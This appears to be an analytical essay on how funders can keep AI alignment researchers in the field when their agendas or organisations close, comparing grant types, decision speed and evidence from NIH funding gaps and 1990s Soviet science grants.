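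A bridge grant lets someone continue the same work until they find longer-term funding. Demski needed something like this after leaving MIRI in 2024. Bridge grants favour continuing the same agenda elsewhere, because recipients usually have to ask the funder before changing subject.

An exploration grant pays for time to decide what to do next. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* gives the example of a senior machine-learning engineer who leaves an AI company and spends six months studying and exploring careers in AI risk. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, offers similar grants with closer supervision. According to its *Career Transition Grants*, recipients work on the transition full-time, send weekly updates and meet BlueDot regularly to decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan.

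A retraining stipend pays someone to learn a particular skill. For instance, a recent physics PhD could spend six months on a machine-learning curriculum and small interpretability projects. Coefficient Giving also funds degrees, including law and public policy, which BlueDot generally won't fund. The pivot penalty appears with or without grant funding, so a stipend probably won't prevent a slow start in the new subject.

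A funder can also make a final grant to an organisation that is closing, and the directors then decide how much to spend on salaries, severance or writing up the research. Fiscal sponsorship lets a project receive grants through an existing charity. MIRI considered it for its Agent Foundations team. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants mostly in AI safety, paid $99,330 to a project called Alignment Ecosystem Development through Ashgro, the charity that handles part of Eisenstat's funding. Sponsorship provides no money, so the researchers still have to find a donor.

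| Funding | Who receives it | What it commits them to | Destination it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severance | The researcher | Usually nothing | Any, including exit |
| Bridge grant | The researcher or team | The same work | The same agenda elsewhere |
| Exploration grant | The researcher | A serious search for a new role | Another agenda, or governance |
| Retraining stipend | The researcher | A course of study | Whatever the new skill is for |
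| Final grant | The closing organisation | An orderly closure | Whatever the directors choose |
| Fiscal sponsorship | A host charity, for the project | The purpose the donor paid for | The same agenda, or a new organisation |

Having to return unspent money also weakens the incentive to take a new job early. BlueDot wants unspent money back if the recipient takes a full-time job, and Coefficient Giving may change a grant if the recipient gets other income. Someone with $60,000 for twelve months who has to return what's left gives up $40,000 by accepting a job after four months, whereas someone who had received $60,000 in severance would keep it all. The rule is reasonable because returned money can help somebody else, but a funder could restore some of the incentive by letting people keep an extra month's money when they start a new job.

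### Why a fast answer can matter more than a large grant

Suppose a researcher has four months of savings. On the day their job ends, they apply for a grant, and a software company offers them a job that they must accept or refuse within three weeks. They have a 40% chance of getting the grant, close to the 37.4% of applications that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted between January 2022 and April 2023, according to the fund's payout report by Asya Bergal and colleagues.

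The researcher values the software job at 80 points, a modest grant at 100 and a larger grant at 120. Having neither a grant nor a job, with most of their savings gone, is worth 30. These figures are invented.

If the funder offering the modest grant answers within two weeks, the researcher can wait for the answer before replying to the company, so they lose nothing by applying. They have a 40% chance of taking the grant and staying in the field, and otherwise they take the job, so applying is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 80 = 88 points.

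The funder offering the larger grant takes three months. The researcher now has to answer the company first, and refusing the job is worth only 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 30 = 66 points. They take the job and the field loses them, although the slow grant was larger and just as likely. It would have to be worth more than 155 points to change their mind. In general, it is worth waiting for a slow answer only if

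p > (J − F) / (G − F)

where p is the chance of getting the grant, J the value of the job, G the value of the grant and F the value of ending up with neither. In this example, p would have to be above 56%.

Savings affect the decision mainly by raising F. A three-month wait uses up most of four months' savings, and someone with two months' savings can't wait that long. If more savings raised F from 30 to 55, refusing the job would be worth 81 points and the researcher would wait. Slow funders therefore tend to lose people who have little money. Severance or a small grant that arrives first can make up for this. For someone who spends $5,000 a month, $20,000 covers four more months of waiting for a larger grant.

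The example is simplified. Some companies will extend a deadline, and a researcher with children or a visa tied to a job may choose not to wait for the grant even when waiting has the better expected outcome. Of those who do wait, 60% end up with neither the grant nor the job.

Actual decision times differ enough for this to matter. In the next table, the fastest programme is the one described in BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*, and the slowest is Coefficient Giving's call for projects that build the field's capacity, summarised in UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*.

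| Programme | Typical size | Time to a decision | Answer within three weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants (BlueDot) | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | Yes |
| Career Transition Grants (BlueDot) | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 2 weeks | Usually |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–23 | About $37,000 on average | Median of 29 days | Less than half the time |
| Career development and transition funding (Coefficient Giving) | Depends on the plan | Aims for 6 weeks | Probably not |
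| Capacity-building call (UC Santa Cruz) | About $300,000 on average | Mostly within 3 months | Probably not |

Coefficient Giving aims to answer individual applicants in about the time it took to confirm Resolution's $160 million. It may be able to decide faster if asked, so applicants with a competing offer should mention the deadline.

### What happens when laboratory funding arrives late

The example assumes that a field can lose someone for years because of a short gap. The best evidence for this comes from biomedical laboratories in the United States. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studies the R01, the main research grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). An R01 usually lasts four or five years, and then the laboratory has to apply for renewal. Even when the NIH renews the grant, the new money can arrive late, for instance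 because Congress hasn't passed a budget.

Tham and colleagues looked only at grants that the NIH renewed, and counted a gap of more than 30 days as an interruption. About a fifth of the grants had one, and the median interruption lasted 88 days. They used grant spending records from 33 universities to identify who worked in each laboratory, then linked these people to tax and employment records from 2005 to 2018.

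They then used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in an outcome for one group and subtracts the change for a comparison group over the same period. Here the first group worked in laboratories whose funding was interrupted, and the comparison group worked in laboratories with continuous funding. The method assumes that employment in the two groups would have changed similarly without the interruption, which is plausible because it had followed similar trends before the grants ran out.

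For people in laboratories with a single R01, an interruption raised the chance of not working in the US by 3 percentage points, and the effect lasted at least five years. Tham and colleagues describe this as an increase of almost 40%, measured against the rise in laboratories without an interruption. In those laboratories, the share not working in the US rose by about 8 points, from 4.2% just before the grant expired to 12.3% five years later. Most people in the interrupted laboratories kept working in the US.

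The effect was 6.1 percentage points for postdocs and graduate students, but Tham and colleagues found no effect on professors, who often have long-term contracts. About half of the extra people who weren't working in the US were also missing from the 2020 census, so they had probably moved abroad. Some could have continued their research there, but 87% of the effect came from people who weren't publishing.

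Staff who stayed in the US workforce earned about 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. They changed universities more often but were no more likely to start a job in industry, so better pay elsewhere doesn't seem to explain why they moved. The earnings figure is less certain than the employment figure because it excludes anyone who had a year without US earnings.

Interruptions had no effect on employment in laboratories with more than one R01, because their leaders could move salaries from one grant to another. Universities sometimes offer bridge funding to laboratories that can't do this, but the laboratory heads Tham and colleagues interviewed said the amounts were usually too small to keep people from leaving. One lost a technician who had started another job before the money came.

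Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. Tham and colleagues concluded that universities fail to bridge even fairly short gaps. Staff also don't know how long a gap will last, so many may decide to leave before its length matters. Either way, a bridge grant that arrives in the fourth month will probably be too late to keep the people who were going to leave.

### Emergency grants for Soviet scientists

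Money that arrives quickly can keep people in research even after their old funding has ended permanently. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, public funding for its scientists almost disappeared, and some went months without pay. The financier George Soros set up the International Science Foundation, which in 1993 gave more than 26,000 scientists $500 each, about a year's salary.

The foundation chose a rule it could apply quickly. Scientists qualified if they had published at least three articles in recognised journals since 1988, had a low income and had not spent long abroad in 1992. They had to promise to spend most of 1993 on research, but nobody checked. The foundation paid the grants within four months of announcing them.

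Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, used this rule to estimate the grants' effect. A physicist who had published two articles in 1992 and one in 1988 qualified, while one who had published two in 1992 and one in 1987 did not. Two such physicists are otherwise much alike, so a later difference between groups of them probably comes from the grant.

Some eligible scientists never applied, and those just inside the eligibility cutoff were only about 15 percentage points more likely to receive a grant than those just outside it. Ganguli adjusted for this by scaling up the difference between the two groups. This also magnifies any errors, so the exact sizes of the effects are less reliable than their direction.

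Scientists just below the grant cutoff published an average of 3.5 articles between 1994 and 2002, and a grant added about 4.8. About half of the scientists just below the cutoff were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and a grant raised that share by 40 percentage points. The published version, Ganguli (2017), also found that the grants more than doubled publications near the cutoff, kept scientists in research and had long-lasting effects.

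Surprisingly, one payment had effects for nearly a decade. Ganguli suggests that the money may have supported people until the economy improved, kept them in touch with other researchers or given them hope of more grants later. The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right. It also counts anyone who stopped publishing as having left science, including people who continued to teach.

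In Moscow, the grants had no detectable effect on whether scientists stayed in science, though they seem to have discouraged some from emigrating. Prices were higher in Moscow than in other cities, so the same $500 bought less. Scientists there also had better alternatives to the grants, because the city had more funders and more jobs outside science.

### How far these results apply to alignment

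A good machine-learning engineer leaving an alignment agenda is more like the scientists in Moscow. The engineer may have several offers, some paying much more than a nonprofit can, so a grant is unlikely to decide whether they stay. A modest grant could make a large difference to a theorist with few other job options, who is more like the scientists elsewhere. But a theorist's annual salary is closer to $150,000 than $500, so alignment funders can't afford to be as generous relative to pay as Soros was.

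The fall in earnings among the NIH-funded staff may not apply to engineers. Someone who moves from a small alignment organisation to a large AI company could easily earn more, which makes leaving the field permanently more attractive than it was for a laboratory technician.

Most alignment agendas have few funders, so they are closer to a laboratory with one NIH R01 grant than to a laboratory with several. If a researcher's only funder loses interest, there is no other grant to pay their salary. A second funder would help, even with a small grant, if it made its decisions independently.

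Most alignment researchers also work for companies or private nonprofits, without tenure, so even a senior theorist can be as exposed to job loss as a postdoc. However, a private employer can pay severance on someone's last day without an application, sooner than any foundation could. The gaps in NIH funding were temporary and ended in renewal, whereas a wind-down ends the old job permanently, so its effects on retention could well be larger.

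### The funders in late 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the main places where individuals could apply for small grants, is closing. Since 2017 it has made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Its managers had other valuable work to do, and other funders had started large programmes, including grants for career transitions. Unusual grants, including some to individuals, had also created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund.

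The managers will direct about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applications and similar projects. They will distribute much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors consider the same applications. Its first round should distribute $15 million to $25 million, and further rounds should follow about every three months. People can apply at any time, but someone who just misses a round may wait longer than the researcher in the timing example could.

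The other $0.9 million or so goes to the Transformative AI Fund, which launched in August 2026 with about $1 million in total. It supports technical AI safety, governance and efforts to build the field, according to *Transformative AI Fund*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of its grants will be under $150,000. At $150,000 each, its starting money would pay fewer than seven people for a year.

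The new fund's team thinks the field already has plenty of ways to find and train people but too few ways to start organisations. Individuals can still apply, but a displaced researcher with a plan for a new project is a better fit than one who wants six months to think. The team knows that slow decisions push applicants into safer jobs and intends to answer quickly, but it has not yet promised a response time.

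Donors who relied on outside evaluations now have less guidance. Giving What We Can explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that its favourable view of the old fund can't carry over to a new team with a different scope. Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund as well.

Funding for AI safety is growing fast, but very little of it pays for transitions. Coefficient Giving gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* puts the programme's total for 2022 to 2025 at about $7.5 million, less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025 alone. Some of that $7.5 million went to people working on other risks.

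People already in the field can apply to Coefficient Giving's programme, but none of its nine examples of suitable applicants is an alignment researcher whose agenda has just ended. Most are students or professionals from outside the field. Mathieu Putz, who worked on the programme's team, described its grants as one-off by default. That suits someone who needs six months to learn a skill, but not a theorist who may need years to find new support for their agenda.

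BlueDot has become a substantial funder of individuals. BlueDot's *Grants* lists $5.3 million in 84 career-transition grants, or about $63,000 each, and $4.3 million in 1,359 rapid grants, or about $3,200 each. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks but make the final decisions itself. This could speed up the process, but someone who applies to both may get a less independent second opinion than they expect.

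### The FTX Future Fund and missing outcome data

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and so did the FTX Future Fund, which had been paying for work on AI safety and other risks. Many grantees lost money they were counting on. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) responded with grants that included $753,162 for individuals changing careers. At $5,000 a month each, that would support about 50 people for three months.

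Nobody seems to have published what happened to FTX's grantees after it collapsed. A study could compare people whose grants had already arrived with people who were still waiting for theirs. If the second group left the field more often, the loss of funding would be a likely cause, because the collapse had nothing to do with how good their research was. An ordinary rejection is weaker evidence, since the funder may have turned the person down for good reasons.

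Outcome data on other grants are also thin. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up what grantees had gone on to do and judged how successful their grants had been. He left out grants if people had given him personal information about them without expecting an evaluation. He shared the individual assessments with some of the fund's members but did not publish them, because he expected some grantees to find them unfair or stressful.

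Coefficient Giving describes four past recipients in detail. One of them, Robi Rahman, spent four months on part-time study and internships, later worked as a data scientist at Epoch AI and is now on MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Another, Bryce Cai, planned to study interpretability and related topics but changed course when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship. He built tests of how well AI agents use biology software, and SecureBio then hired him.

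The funder chose these successes, so we can't tell from them how often the grants work. Even so, Cai thinks he would have moved into AI safety without the money, but several months later. If that is typical, career-transition grants mostly bring good people into the field sooner. A grant to a researcher whose agenda has ended might have a larger or smaller effect, depending on their other offers.

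### Arguments against transition funding

Some researchers should leave the field, and transition funding may only postpone their departure. The NIH study gives this concern some support. Staff in interrupted laboratories left universities earlier than others, but the others caught up within two years, so steady funding had partly delayed departures that would have happened anyway. However, the interruptions also left more people out of the US workforce for at least five years, and others in worse-paid jobs. A few months' support can therefore help even someone who ends up leaving, by giving them time to find a suitable job, but the case for supporting them for years is much weaker.

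Bridge grants can also reward attachment to the old agenda. If two colleagues lose their jobs, the one who insists that the agenda will succeed can apply for a bridge grant, while the one who admits that it failed needs other funding. Severance avoids this by paying both. A funder could do the same by offering equal amounts for continuing the work and for looking for something else to do. Attachment is sometimes justified, as the revival of agent foundations at Resolution suggests, but a funder who thinks it is should judge the agenda on its merits and make an ordinary research grant.

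The objection about cost is harder to answer, since money spent on someone between jobs can't pay for anything else. Dividing the cost of supporting one person by how much the support raises their chance of staying gives a rough way to compare the options. Three months of support at $150,000 a year costs $37,500.

| Rise in the chance of staying | Source of the figure | Cost per extra person who stays |
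|---|---|---|
| 3 points | All staff in single-grant laboratories (Tham and colleagues) | $1.25 million |
| 6.1 points | Postdocs and graduate students (Tham and colleagues) | About $615,000 |
| 40 points | Soviet scientists near the cutoff (Ganguli) | About $94,000 |

None of these is an estimate for alignment, and the studies define staying differently. The table also leaves out the value of any research done during the three months. But it shows that the cost per person retained depends heavily on who gets the money. Paying everyone on a team is expensive if nearly all of them would have stayed or left regardless. Paying only those who want to stay and have no other way to do so would cost much less per person retained.

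Choosing those people takes time, and the people a funder wants to keep may leave while they wait. The Soviet programme avoided this problem with a simple rule. An alignment funder could likewise pay three months' living costs to anyone who had spent at least a year on the closed agenda and had no new job, then take longer to decide on larger grants. Some money would go to people who didn't need it, but for a team of 20 at $5,000 a month each, the payments would cost at most $300,000. A large funder could cover that more easily than a theorist could go three months without income.

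### Who counts as having stayed

Retention in the field is the share of an agenda's former researchers who still work on reducing risks from advanced AI after a stated time. Measuring it requires looking at what people do as well as who employs them.

Hubinger's move to Anthropic counts as staying in the field, because he does safety research there. Someone who joins the same company to make its models more capable doesn't count as staying, even if they hope to influence its decisions from within. They may be right that they can do more good that way, but a measure that counted everybody with good intentions would record hardly any departures. Engineers whose tools serve both safety research and ordinary product development are harder to classify, so it is best to report them separately.

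The same test works for policy bodies. Christiano stayed in the field when he worked for the US government because his job included evaluating the most advanced models. An official at the same agency who wrote standards for ordinary software would not count as working in the field. Cai's work at SecureBio counts because it tests what AI agents could do in biology. If he had moved to vaccine work, he would have left AI safety, though Coefficient Giving could still have called his grant a success because its programme also covers biological risks.

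Small differences in definition can change the result a lot. Suppose a team of 20 breaks up and somebody looks for its members two years later.

| Work after two years | People |
|---|---|
| The same agenda | 3 |
| Another alignment agenda | 4 |
| Safety research at an AI company | 2 |
| Governance or communications | 3 |
| Other work at an AI company | 2 |
| Jobs outside the field | 3 |
| Unknown | 3 |

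Retention is 60% if everyone in the first four rows counts. It falls to 45% if governance and communications roles don't count, and rises to 70% if everyone at an AI company does. Someone who uses that last definition and leaves the three missing people out of the total could report 82%. A useful report would publish the whole table so readers could apply their own definition.

The measured retention rate also depends on when researchers are counted. If a funder gives everyone a one-year bridge grant, retention after a year will be close to 100%, but this shows only that the money hasn't run out. A second count at least a year after the last payment would be more informative.

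To learn whether its grants keep people in the field, a funder could compare applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, much as Ganguli did. The Long-Term Future Fund turned down more than 60% of its applications in 2022–23, so a large funder should have enough near misses to study. In the fund's payout report for that period, 52 of the grantees had asked it not to describe their grants publicly. A funder can protect grantees' privacy by publishing only the totals for each group.
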